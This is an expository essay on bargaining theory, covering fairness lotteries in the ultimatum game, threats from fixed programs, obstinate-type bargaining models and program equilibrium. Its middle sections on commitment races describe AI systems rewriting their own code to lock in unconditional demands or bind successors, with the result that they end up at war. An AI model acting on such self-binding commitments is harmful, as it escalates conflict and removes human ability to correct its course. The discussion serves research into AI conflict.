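A responder who uses the lottery refuses some offers that the proposer made in good faith. If she offers $4 because she believes it is fair, he refuses about one time in six, and they lose $1.67 on average between them. If she believes $3 is fair and offers that, they lose $2.86. A strict minimum of $5 would lose them all $10 in both cases. In a reply printed in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a blog post about voters who withhold support from a party to win concessions, Yudkowsky says the lottery is meant to limit losses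 when people legitimately disagree, not to punish greed.

Some loss may be unavoidable. According to the Arbital article, Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste and also give players no reason to lie about their preferences. Yudkowsky designed the lottery to waste as little as possible while keeping honesty worthwhile. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* argues that a different approach, safe Pareto improvements, can help both sides without their agreeing on what is fair.

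One of Samin's readers doubted that the losses would stay small outside simple games. In complicated bargains, the players' ideas of fairness may differ so widely that the lottery does almost as badly as never giving in. The players could adjust their ideas after each refusal, but this may make a responder exploitable again, since a stubborn proposer can wait for him to lower his standards. Samin would allow such learning among children who are still finding out how much effort things take for each other. He says an adult dealing with aliens probably should not adjust, and certainly not towards an unequal split.

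Another problem arises if the proposer can make a second offer. Suppose she starts by offering $1, which the responder accepts half the time, and offers $5 if he refuses. She averages $7 and he averages $3. Samin advises the responder to turn down her early offers, explain the rule to her, and apply the lottery only to her final offer. This did not convince the reader who had raised the problem, because a proposer may improve her offer for legitimate reasons, such as a disappointing search for another buyer, and the responder often cannot tell this from a tactic.

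### Where the five dollars comes from

The formula works just as well for a greedy responder. Suppose he considers f dollars his fair share and accepts any lower offer x with a probability slightly under (10 − f)/(10 − x). If f is 9, every offer below $9 earns the proposer slightly less than $1 on average, so her best response is to offer $9. He accepts an offer of $5 just under one time in five. The derivation does not single out $5 as the right value of f.

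Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2013 by asking readers to assume a "magical" definition of the fair outcome. A commenter had objected that (12, 12) is not meaningfully equal, because multiplying an agent's utilities by any positive number doesn't change what it prefers. With dollars, equality at least has an obvious meaning. The Arbital article suggests the Shapley value, which gives each player the average amount they would add to the group across all the orders in which the players could join. In the ultimatum game, whoever joins second adds the whole $10, so each player's share is $5.

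Once others share a view of what is fair, no player gains by departing from it, because claiming more leads to refusals and settling for less earns less. The Arbital article therefore likens the fair share to a Schelling focal point. A norm of $5 would be stable for this reason, but so would a norm of $7 for responders.

A commenter under *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which presents the lottery as a practical bargaining tool, asked why a responder who can publish his rule first should settle for half. Another commenter replied that a greedier rule would work on a CDT proposer, but that an ideal proposer would keep the responder's average payoff below $5. She could do this by offering $9 about 55% of the time, but only if she already regards $5 as fair.

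In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that even agreement on $5 would not be enough. The responder's rule works if nearly everyone follows it or if the proposer gives her best response to it. But the responder deliberately chose a rule that does not depend on hers, and she may do the same. If she settled on an offer of $2 before reading anything, his rule cannot raise it. Samin answers that the responder should use the lottery anyway, because the proposer will still earn less than she would have by being fair. She will, but the responder then averages only $1.25, and she may not have considered his rule when she chose hers.

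Yudkowsky agrees that nobody has derived the rule from first principles. He adds that CDT cannot derive Nash equilibria that way either, because each player has to assume the other has already decided to play one. If he is right, the rule is no worse founded than Nash equilibrium play, but someone still has to specify the fair share.

### Turning down four dollars

If the proposer offers $4 and the lottery comes up "refuse," the responder gives up $4 and gains nothing, because the offer can no longer change. Refusing is not a best response at that point, so the lottery is a "non-credible threat" in the standard sense described in the working paper *Credible Threats* (2025).

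A defender of CDT can reply that the responder should have committed in advance to refusing. DiGiovanni notes more generally that a CDT agent can commit in advance to any policy that makes money on average, even if it sometimes loses money later. An LDT responder refuses without such a commitment, because a procedure that accepted every $4 offer would have received more of them.

Both replies depend on the proposer being right to believe that the responder will refuse. A program's code can settle this, but a person who promises to roll a die can ignore the result. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author tried the method on his employer before his annual review. He announced that he would stay for certain if he got the top rating, with probability 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an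 average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. His boss did not see the roll. The author had offered to publish a hash of the seed for a random number generator, which would have let the company check the draw, but his employer did not think that was necessary.

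## A nine-dollar program written by someone who expects you to yield

Suppose a player meets a program whose only line returns 9. It demands $9 from everyone, as a $9 rock does, and the best response is still to demand $1. But somebody wrote this program because she expected players to yield, and she will collect the $9 if they do. The player can't change the program now, but his rule for answering such programs may have affected what she wrote.

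### Refusing the author and not the program

A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 LessWrong post (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues for refusing such demands. Refusing punishes the earlier decision to be unfair, even if nothing capable of deciding remains afterwards. If the author could work out that the player would refuse, she had no reason to write the program and would have done better with a fairer one. The player is in much the same position as a responder whose rule the proposer reads before making an offer, except that here the proposer has left a program to act for her.

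The selective LDT agent in King's *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* likewise refuses anyone who became a rock for the money. Acting through somebody else doesn't help either. A reader of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* noted that companies often try this with customer service staff, who can't negotiate and keep their jobs by sending people away with nothing. Another reader said the opponent is whoever sent the messenger and stands to gain if the player gives in.

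Collecting the money does not make someone an author in this sense. A man who demands nine tenths of everything out of habit keeps what he gets, but he didn't base the demand on how he expected people to answer, so a policy of refusing him would not have prevented it.

### Boulders, animals and rent

Samin's post recommends the simpler policy of responding to the demand and ignoring how it came about. He would use the same lottery for a stone with "Threat" written on it as for a person, even if the stone's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on his answer, because he expects people to throw fewer stones at him if he does. If the demand is $9, he would yield with probability just under 5/9.

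One reader objected that a driver should swerve if a boulder rolls towards his car. He should also swerve for a charging animal that can't predict what he will do. But if drivers swerve for such things, other people have an incentive to look like boulders, or to avoid reasoning about drivers at all.

Samin replied that by a stone he meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game whose payoffs are known. An LDT driver swerves if this has no effect on how many boulders come down the hill, but not if it brings more of them. Samin added that the driver should also refuse to swerve when somebody made the boulder because she believed drivers in general would swerve, even if she had never thought about LDT. This is close to King's selective agent. The reply and the post are compatible if the player bases his response on the origin of a demand when he knows it and uses the lottery when he doesn't.

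An unpleasant consequence is not always a threat. One of Samin's readers gave the example of a lender that repossesses a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The reader's test for a threat was whether the party carrying out the consequence ends up worse off than if it had never mentioned it. By this test the lender isn't making a threat, since it takes the house to recover its money. Samin agreed, and said that LDT agents pay their rent for a similar reason. The landlord evicts people who don't pay because he wants a tenant who does, and he would do so even if the prospect of eviction frightened no one.

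By this test, a $9 program is a threat. If the player refuses, the program's author gets nothing, when she could have had $5. The program would not be a threat if somebody else were waiting to take $1 and leave her $9, because the player's refusal would then cost the player a dollar without costing her anything.

Criminal law is a harder case. Samin thinks that a punishment that exists only as a deterrent would not work on smarter people. A reader answered that a smart individual should still take it seriously, because the state has reason to punish him as an example to others. Samin replied that a society made up mostly of smart people would overthrow a government that treated them unfairly. They have different populations in mind. A legislature sets one penalty for everyone, so it won't change the penalty because one citizen is willing to defy it, but it might if most citizens are.

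### What each policy earns

How much a player loses by refusing depends on how many of the demands he faces are natural. Suppose a share n of his opponents are natural $9 rocks. The others are authors who predict his rule correctly, care only about their own dollars, and choose between sending a $9 program and splitting the money evenly.

If he always yields, every author sends a $9 program, and he earns $1 from every opponent. If he never yields, every author chooses the even split, and he gets $5 from each of them and nothing from the rocks, for an average of 5(1 − n) dollars. If he yields with probability just under 5/9, the authors still prefer the even split, and he averages about 56 cents from each rock, which raises his overall average to about 5(1 − n) + 5n/9. A player who can tell rocks from programs and yields only to the rocks averages 5(1 − n) + n.

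| Share of natural rocks | Yields to natural rocks only | Always yields | Yields just under 5/9 of the time | Never yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.60 | $1.00 | $4.56 | $4.50 |
| 50% | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.78 | $2.50 |
| 80% | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.44 | $1.00 |
| 90% | $1.40 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 95% | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.78 | $0.25 |

For a player who cannot tell the two apart, always yielding is best only if n exceeds 0.9. No other probability of yielding is better than the two in the table. If he yields with a probability below 5/9, the authors always split evenly, so he does best to yield to the rocks as often as he can within that range. Above 5/9, they all send $9 programs, so he does best to take the dollar every time. He should therefore never refuse outright if there are any rocks.

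Knowing where a demand came from adds surprisingly little to what the player could earn without it. It adds the most, 40 cents, when nine opponents in ten are rocks, and 22 cents when half are. The large gap in the table is between always yielding and the other strategies when authors are common.

The result depends on how well the authors can predict him. An author who would send a $9 program whatever his rule is has the same effect on his earnings as a rock, even though she wants the money and hopes he will yield. The 90% should therefore include everyone whose demand his rule could not have changed.

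### Programs with a hidden history

An author who knows that the player yields to natural rocks will try to pass her program off as one. If she always succeeds, the selective policy has the same result as always yielding, and the player earns $1. Her program really is fixed, and she is lying only about where it came from.

But he does not have to catch every forgery. Suppose he refuses programs he recognises as designed and yields to everything that looks natural. If he recognises a forgery with probability t, it earns its author 9(1 − t) dollars on average. That is less than $5 once t is above 4/9, so forging is unprofitable even if he misses just over half of all forgeries. If he catches only one in five, he can still make forging unprofitable by yielding to natural-looking programs a little less than 70% of the time. Samin similarly suggests using a tranquilliser gun some of the time on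 animals that may be people in disguise.

The commenter under *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that a perfect disguise would stop working if enough people used it. The disguise depends on players not suspecting the rock, but they have reason to suspect any rock they meet once unfair authors have written most of those in circulation. He calls predictions of this kind "anti-inductive", meaning that they become less accurate as people exploit them.

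The player's own experience can mislead him in the same way. If his policy deters every author, all the $9 demands he sees will come from natural rocks, and each refusal will look like a dollar wasted. If he concludes that authors no longer exist and starts to yield, they will have a reason to write $9 programs again.

Natural rocks also lose out when many programs are written by people who expect the other player to yield. A player who can't tell these programs from natural rocks refuses both, so a natural rock gets nothing 44% of the time because of other people's imitations. If the natural rock is a man with a lifelong habit of asking for nine tenths, he might mind the loss.

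### Commitment races

So far only one side has been able to send a program. If both can, each may want to send one first. *The Commitment Races problem*, written by Daniel Kokotajlo in 2019, defines a commitment race as a contest in which agents want to bind themselves as early as possible. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats, however those threats arose, unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. In a game of Chicken between two such agents, whoever throws out the steering wheel first wins.

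Which agent moves "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If one player settles on $9 without considering her opponent, and he reads her program before responding, she has the advantage even if he started thinking a year earlier.

In the symmetrical game, suppose each player can either bind herself to demand $9 before looking at the other, or wait and look. A player who waits yields to one who is bound and gets $1. Two who wait get $5 each, and two who are bound get nothing. Binding yourself therefore gains you $4 if your opponent waits and loses you $1 if she is bound, so it pays better on average if you think the chance that she has bound herself is below 80%. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each binds herself 80% of the time, and both get nothing in 64% of plays. They average $1.80 each, compared with the $5 each would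 get if both waited.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Neither can check what the other has done until after a delay, and by then both are committed to incompatible demands. Each could have promised to back down if the demands conflicted. But that promise would let the other side demand more, so each may prefer to make its demand unconditional.

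In Kokotajlo's example, neither side is trying to take advantage. Two AI systems each think about game theory for a while, then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers a demand bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. They meet many years later and end up at war.

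For an ordinary split of $10, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each player $5. They can differ if the players are in asymmetrical positions. Suppose one player can use at most $5, while the other can use all $10. The Nash solution still gives them $5 each, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in the ratio of five to ten, so the first player gets about $3.33 and the second about $6.67. If each player commits to the solution they prefer, their demands total $11.67 and they both get nothing.

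Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make bad commitments, because they have a motive to commit before they have thought enough to foresee this problem. All of them would benefit if everyone learned more about the world before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. He also expects AI systems to find commitment easier than people do, since they can alter their own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which could have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

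One objection is that an agent foolish enough to fall for this would also fall for many other arguments for acting at once, and so be harmless. He answers only that it would be nice if this were true. In 2019 he was not certain that the problem was a big one, but in a note from September 2020 he called it one of the most important things to be thinking about.

### An easy solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, published on 12 April 2025, disputes the need to hurry. A player has to commit before he reads the other side's commitment, but he can choose when to read it. (He still faces a more remote deadline, because if he spends an enormous amount of computation on his decision, simulating him may take too much computation for others.) So each side can wait to read the other's commitment until it has worked out a sensible demand and committed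 to it. A threat made in the meantime has no effect, because its target commits before seeing it.

The post's author did not think agents as simple as rocks would upset this. Real rocks are stupid and have little to bargain with. If something more intelligent made the rock, one is bargaining with the maker.

Two careful players may still ask for slightly too much. In the symmetrical game, both get nothing if their demands total more than $10, but the post describes commitments with a milder penalty. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty triggers another, but they shrink at each step and settle when both sides have 47%. The extra half point discourages gambling. Without it, a player could demand 70% in the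 hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%, and still end up with 49% if the other side was firm.

The penalty is mild only if the demands add up to only slightly more than 100%. By the same arithmetic, two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two demands of two thirds would leave both with nothing. The post predicts that superintelligent players would guess each other's demands well enough to avoid such large penalties.

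He became less confident within a few days. On 13 April, he added a note giving the solution only a 75% chance of working, because a player might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while deciding what to commit to. On 16 April, he reported a possibly fatal flaw.

Suppose a player commits to refusing $9 programs, but makes an exception for anyone who became a rock before finding out about the exception. He gains a dollar from each such opponent, and the exception seems unlikely to increase the number of rocks he meets, because it excludes anyone whose decision it influenced. But other players have the same reason to adopt it. If they do, an agent that becomes a rock without knowing that this is a winning strategy gets $9 from each of them, while an agent that works this out first gets nothing by becoming a rock. This is close to the danger Kokotajlo described. The author still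 thought his scheme could keep a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster, but he no longer claimed that players could easily avoid each other's influence.

He then considered whether the commenter's argument about punishing the earlier decision could close the gap. This requires a refusal to influence people who never simulated the player and perhaps could not have. He first thought this impossible, but later allowed that a complicated mind may decide using simpler procedures, and that a less capable author could imagine some of them well enough to be deterred. Samin needs something like this when he refuses boulders made by people who had only a general belief about drivers. His policy helps determine that belief if it reflects how agents like him behave, but if they formed it by guessing, his refusal comes too late to affect them.

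### What the author believed

This disagreement resurfaced in 2026, when DiGiovanni posted on LessWrong the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Samin commented that he expected smart LDT agents to handle disagreements about fairness without such improvements, and cited his post on the lottery. According to that post, it does not matter if the other player commits first, because an unfair commitment would earn her less than a fair deal.

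DiGiovanni replied that this leaves out the actual problem, which is that an author has to commit based on what she believes at the time. Even if it is irrational to threaten someone you know to be using the lottery, she may have believed that her opponent would use some other policy.

An author who thinks her opponent will yield with probability y expects 9y dollars from a $9 program, so she prefers it to an even split if y is above 5/9. Suppose she believes that three in four players always yield and the rest never do. She expects $6.75 and sends the program. But her opponent uses the lottery, so she averages just under $5 and he averages 56 cents. Compared with an even split, which would have given them $5 each, her mistake costs her a few cents and him $4.44.

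Because the lottery costs her so little, she would gain very little by finding out his real policy before she commits. He could give her a stronger reason to find out by yielding only a quarter of the time, which would cut her average to $2.25, but he would then get only 25 cents from each natural rock instead of 56.

In his 2023 post, DiGiovanni makes the same distinction between what looks good before and after the other side's policy is known. All parties may regret a conflict that some of them were right to risk, given their beliefs. He thinks this also applies to updateless agents, which follow the policy that seemed best before they learned anything about their situation. Such an agent can prepare for many contingencies, but it still has an incentive to make its demands independent of other agents' decisions, because a demand that responds to pressure attracts more pressure. *Updatelessness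 doesn't solve most problems* (2024) adds that updateless agents with different starting beliefs may settle on policies that clash, and its author had seen no convincing argument that superintelligences would mostly avoid this. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objects to treating the matter as settled.

A commenter under *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* also stressed that both sides have the same reason to fix a policy and ignore the other's. Nothing in the game determines which side should give way. The commenter thought that something outside the game might, such as cooperation among the targets of threats, but that other factors could favour those who make the threats.

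Samin's conclusion therefore requires authors to have beliefs about the player's policy that are accurate enough to deter them. They must also think an even split is available, since otherwise they give up nothing by demanding more. DiGiovanni only has to assume that some authors commit under mistaken beliefs and cannot back out afterwards. He does not have to claim that the player should yield. If these authors and the natural rocks together make up less than 90% of the opponents in the earlier calculation, the lottery is still better than always yielding, but the player will meet more $9 programs than Samin expects and get nothing from 44% of them.

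## An opponent who may only be pretending to be fixed

A player who can read his opponent's program can at least see that it will never ask for less than $9, even if he can't tell who wrote it or why. Without the code, he sees only the demand, and a flexible player who would take $1 if pressed can pose as a fixed one by asking for $9.

### A demand made only once

Suppose the opponent demands $9 with probability m and $5 otherwise. As with the $9 rock, demanding $1 beats demanding $5 only if m is above 0.8, but m now covers bluffers as well as truly fixed players. If 1% of players are truly fixed, m exceeds 0.8 only if about 80% of the others bluff.

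Rare fixed players change little in a single play. If all the flexible players ask for $5, the 1% who are fixed cost each of them 5 cents on average. If the flexible players instead mix between $9 and $1, 8/9 of all demands are still for $9, and the fixed players only reduce how often the flexible players need to bluff to reach that figure. Nobody can tell from a single demand whether a player would stick to it, but if the bargaining goes on, each refusal to back down is evidence that they would.

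### One player who may be insistent

Economists call a bargainer who never changes his demand an obstinate type. Abreu and Gul, in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), define one as a player who always demands the same share, accepts any offer that gives him at least that much, and rejects everything else. They build on Roger Myerson's 1991 game theory textbook, which analysed alternating offers between a player known to be flexible and one who may be obstinate, when delay hurts both.

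Suppose she is known to be flexible, and there is a small chance that he is fixed at $9. If he is flexible too, he will admit it only if that gets him at least as much as continuing to pretend. She can't hold out forever, because the longer he insists, the more likely it is that he is fixed. Once she is about to give in, he will certainly wait, so she gains nothing by holding out for the last stretch and should give in before it. The same reasoning then applies to the stretch before that, and so on back to the start. Myerson showed that as the time between offers shrinks to zero, she concedes the $9 without delay, however small the initial chance that he was fixed and whichever of them is more impatient.

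This is a version of the Coase conjecture, an older claim about a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values the goods. If the seller can revise her price quickly, she and the buyer agree almost at once on a price equal to the lowest value the buyer might place on them.

### The war of attrition

In Abreu and Gul's model, each player may be fixed. Suppose each has demanded $9. If she comes down to $5, she reveals that she is flexible, while he may still be fixed. She is then in the position of Myerson's flexible player and ends up with $1. Halfway offers are therefore useless, so each player can only hold out or concede completely, and each hopes the other will concede first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

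To see how fast the players concede, let both demand a share a of the pie, where a is more than one half, and let both discount the future at a rate r. A player who concedes now gets 1 − a. If she waits for a short time dt instead, the delay costs her r(1 − a)dt. But if he concedes at a rate λ, there is a chance λdt that he gives in during that time, in which case she gets a instead of 1 − a and gains 2a − 1. She is indifferent between conceding and waiting when

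λ(2a − 1) = r(1 − a), so λ = r(1 − a)/(2a − 1).

Each player must concede at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. If one player conceded faster, the other would do better to wait, and if one conceded more slowly, the other would concede immediately.

For demands of $9, a is 0.9 and the rate is r/8. For demands of $6, the rate is 2r, which is sixteen times as fast. Greedier demands make players slower to concede. A player who would get only $1 by conceding loses little by waiting, so even a small chance of winning $8 more is enough to keep her from conceding.

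Only flexible players ever concede, so a player who has held out for a long time is more likely to be fixed. If the initial chance that he is fixed is z, the chance that he has not conceded by time t is e^(−λt), and the chance that he is fixed, given that he hasn't conceded, is z·e^(λt). This reaches 1 at

T = −ln(z)/λ.

By then, every flexible player has conceded. The table shows how long this takes if 1% of players are fixed and r is 5% a period, so a dollar next period is worth about 95 cents now.

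| | Both demand $9 | Both demand $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of concession per period | 0.625% | 10% |
| Periods until a player who holds out is 10% likely to be fixed | 368 | 23 |
| Periods until he is 50% likely to be fixed | 626 | 39 |
| Periods until he is certain to be fixed | 737 | 46 |
| Periods within which half of all standoffs end | 55 | 3.5 |
| Expected payoff to a flexible player | $1 | $4 |

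Most standoffs end well before the maximum, since either player may concede. The players fail to agree only if both are fixed, which happens once in 10,000 cases here.

Almost all the waste comes from delay. When both players demand $9, conceding immediately is one of a flexible player's best responses, so on average she earns only the $1 she would get that way. Two flexible players therefore expect $2 between them and lose the other $8 by waiting. A truly fixed player earns slightly less than $1, because he can't concede and collect a dollar at the end of a long standoff, as a flexible player can. His stubbornness gains him nothing because the bluffers have made opponents so slow to yield.

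In the single play, both an even split and a mixture of $9 and $1 were equilibria. Abreu and Gul prove that this game has only one equilibrium once the demands are set, and that it doesn't depend on who makes offers when, provided both players can make them often. They contrast this with Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining between players known to be flexible, where the division depends on how long each has to wait to make an offer, even if all the waits are very short. Their result can fail if some obstinate players would accept less than they demand, because the other player then has a reason to offer something between the two demands.

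*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the model in laboratory experiments. Subjects imitated the obstinate types, and the results agreed qualitatively with the theory.

### Small differences in reputation

A player who is more likely to be fixed than her opponent has a large advantage, even if both chances are tiny. Suppose both demand $9, but she has a 2% chance of being fixed and he has a 1% chance. At the usual rate of concession, she would be known to be fixed after 626 periods, and he only after 737.

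This can't be an equilibrium. After 626 periods, he would be sure she was fixed, and if he were flexible he would concede then. She would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand to collect the $9, so he would no longer have a reason to wait. Both players must therefore reach certainty at the same time. To make this happen, he concedes at the start with probability 50%. If he doesn't, the chance that he is fixed doubles to 2%, and they continue as equals. She averages $5 and he averages $1. The result would be the same if the chances were two in a million and one in a million.

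The size of the demand matters too, and posing as an extremist is a mistake against someone posing as a moderate. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being fixed, but she demands $9 and he demands $6. He gives in at a rate of 4% a period, because waiting delays the $4 he has left her, and she needs a good chance that he will give in to keep waiting. She gives in at only 1% a period, because waiting delays only $1 for him. His reputation for being fixed therefore grows four times as fast as hers, and she has to concede at the start about 97% of the time. She averages $4 and he averages $5.84.

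### When fixed players become rare

In Abreu and Gul's full model, obstinate players make many different demands, and a flexible player chooses which kind of obstinate player to imitate. As obstinate players become rarer, imitating a greedy one becomes less useful, because the player whose reputation for obstinacy grows more slowly gives in at the start with a probability that approaches 1. Kambe had already found this effect in a related model.

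Abreu and Gul prove that as the players' chances of being obstinate go to zero, delay disappears and the players share the pie in inverse proportion to their discount rates. With rates of 5% and 10%, the more patient player gets $6.67 and the other $3.33. With equal rates, they get $5 each. For this to hold, the two chances must go to zero at the same rate, so that neither becomes negligible compared with the other. The obstinate types' demands must also cover the range of possible shares closely enough that a flexible player can always imitate a type who demands close to the share she would get in the limit.

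Delay usually disappears even if the demands leave gaps, though the players then agree on a compromise that depends on which demands exist. The exception is when r₁/(1 − a₁) equals r₂/(1 − a₂) for some pair of demands a₁ and a₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the players' discount rates. Abreu and Gul call this case non-generic, because a slight change in any of the numbers would break the equality. But it includes every game in which equally patient players make the same demand, as in the table above. If $9 is the only demand that obstinate players make, making them rarer doesn't help. With only one fixed player in a million, the average standoff still lasts about 80 periods and each flexible player still expects $1, while the longest possible standoff grows from 737 periods to 2,210.

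Compte and Jehiel studied a symmetrical model of this kind in which different obstinate players may make different fixed demands. Flexible players imitate only the lowest demand above half. If that demand is $6 out of $10, each flexible player expects to get $4, so an average of $2 is lost, however rare obstinate players are.

A few players who insist on exactly half would remove this waste in the limit, as the chance of being fixed approaches zero, but only slowly. Suppose she demands $5, he demands $6, and each has a 1% chance of being fixed. He gives in at the start only 60% of the time. For that figure to reach 90%, the chance of being fixed would have to fall to one in 100,000. The limit is therefore a poor guide when one program in a hundred really is fixed.

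### Commitments that may fail

Obstinate types are fixed from the start, but other economists have studied players who try to bind themselves, as Schelling described, and may fail. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982), both players make demands at once, and if the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. As *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises the result, disagreement can occur, and if large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of it.

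A simplified version of the $10 game shows why weak commitments make conflict unavoidable. Each player can try to bind himself to a demand of $9, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one player is bound, he gets $9 and the other gets $1. If neither is bound, they split the money evenly. If both are bound, they get nothing.

If she doesn't try to bind herself, he gains by trying to bind himself, because he averages 5 + 4q dollars instead of $5, where q is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If she does try, he averages 5(1 − q²) dollars if he tries too and 5 − 4q if he doesn't, so trying is better whenever q is below 0.8. When both try, an attempt that usually fails does little harm, and it sometimes wins $9. If q is one half, both players therefore try, and they end up with nothing in a quarter of plays. They average $3.75 each, instead of the $5 they would have had if neither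 had tried.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a similar conclusion in 2008 for a model in which trying to bind oneself also has a small cost. If attempts never fail, one player may take everything while the other doesn't try, because paying to bind himself gains him nothing against an opponent who is certain to be bound. If attempts can fail, both players try, and conflict occurs with probability q². The limit of 0.8 in the $10 game comes from the dollar left for the player who holds back. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, players can leave less than that. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, aggressive and incompatible attempts "may be unavoidable" if players can make them only before the negotiations and cannot be certain of success.

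Bargaining can also turn into a war of attrition without any bluffing. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that are real but lapse at random, after which a player may make a new one. The players start with incompatible offers and agree once one of the commitments lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the agreement.

In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur considers players who are probably free to compromise but may be committed. As the power to commit goes to zero on both sides, every equilibrium approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, weighted by bargaining power. Similarly, in the $10 game with q at 10%, both players still try to bind themselves, but they fail to agree in only 1% of plays and average $4.95 each.

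### What readable code would change

Uncertainty causes most of the inefficiency in these models. According to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), bargainers reach an efficient agreement if everyone knows the penalty for backing down and chance plays no part, and commitments then typically affect only how they divide the money.

Readable code would provide this knowledge about programs. If a program demands $9 but contains a line that makes it settle for $1 after ten periods, an opponent who reads that line will wait ten periods rather than yield to the bluff. But a program doesn't have to hold out forever. At a discount rate of 5% a period, $9 is worth less than $1 today if it arrives more than about 44 periods from now, so a flexible player would yield at once to a program whose code shows it will hold out longer than that.

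Suppose again that 1% of players are fixed at $9 and the rest are flexible and equally patient. When nobody can read code, everyone averages about $1. When everyone can, two flexible players recognise each other and can split the money evenly. A flexible player who meets a fixed one takes the remaining dollar immediately. Flexible players then average $4.96. Fixed players average $8.91, because they get $9 from everyone except each other.

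So readable code helps both groups, but it helps the fixed players far more. They earned slightly less than flexible players when bluffing was possible, and now they earn almost $4 more. This gives people a reason to send programs that really are fixed, as in a commitment race, unless flexible players can recognize and refuse programs written for profit.

People don't always fully exploit a visible commitment. Chlaß and Miettinen ran an ultimatum game over 12 euros in which the proposer kept 2 euros and the responder got nothing if they failed to agree. In one treatment, the responder could first commit to a minimum acceptable offer, which the proposer saw before making an offer. A responder who cares only about money should insist on 10 euros. Most responders committed to roughly half of the 12 euros or a little more, and were less aggressive than proposers in the ordinary game. When both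 sides could commit simultaneously, they settled even more closely around an even split. In the late rounds of both commitment treatments, almost no money was wasted, while responders in the ordinary game, whose minimum the proposer could not see, were still rejecting low offers.

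## Two programs that read each other before they make a demand

When only one side adjusts to what it reads, the side that never adjusts benefits from readable code. A program game lets both sides adjust. The players submit programs at the same time, and each program receives the other's code as input and returns a demand. Only the programs can read the other side's code, since the players choose simultaneously. For simplicity, a program that never returns a demand counts as demanding $10. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would earn more by submitting a different one.

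### Programs that look for a copy of themselves

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) independently devised the same program for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz arrived at it again in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) and defined program equilibrium. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

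In the $10 game, the equivalent program demands $5 if the other program's code is identical to its own and $10 otherwise. If both players submit this copy-checker, each gets $5. If one player submits anything else, the copy-checker demands $10. The lowest possible demand is $1, so the total is at least $11 and the deviating player gets nothing. This is true for every deviation, so two copy-checkers are an equilibrium.

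Demanding $10 also hurts the player who does it. A copy-checker that meets a program that always demands $1 loses the $9 it could have had. The equilibrium still holds, because neither player deviates and so neither ever demands $10.

If the rules capped demands at $9, the harshest punishment would leave $1, which a program that demands $1 would collect. The table shows what a player earns against a copy-checker under each rule.

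| Program submitted against a copy-checker | Punishment of $10 | Punishment of $9 |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | $5 | $5 |
| A copy with one extra comment in the code | $0 | $0 |
| Always demands $9 | $0 | $0 |
| Always demands $5 | $0 | $0 |
| Always demands $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Gives the best response | $0 | $1 |

The even split still holds under the cap, since $1 is less than $5. But the punisher now gets $9 from an opponent who takes the dollar, so punishing is profitable.

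### The folk theorem

The same construction works for uneven splits. Tennenholtz's programs can act differently for each player, so one program can demand $7 for the first player and $3 for the second if both players submit it, and $10 otherwise. He proves that payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium exactly when they are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some pair of strategies produces them, and individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to when they play their best response. Results like this are called folk theorems, after a similar result about indefinitely repeated games.

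In the $10 game, the minimax payoff is zero, because a demand of $10 leaves the other player nothing. Every pair of compatible demands gives both players more than that, so all 45 such pairs can be equilibria of the program game. Only nine of them add up to exactly $10. The other 36 leave money unclaimed and are not equilibria of the ordinary game, since either player could ask for more. For example, two programs can each demand $1 from an exact copy and $10 from anything else. This leaves $8 unclaimed, but a player who switches to a program that demands more gets nothing, because the other program then demands $10.

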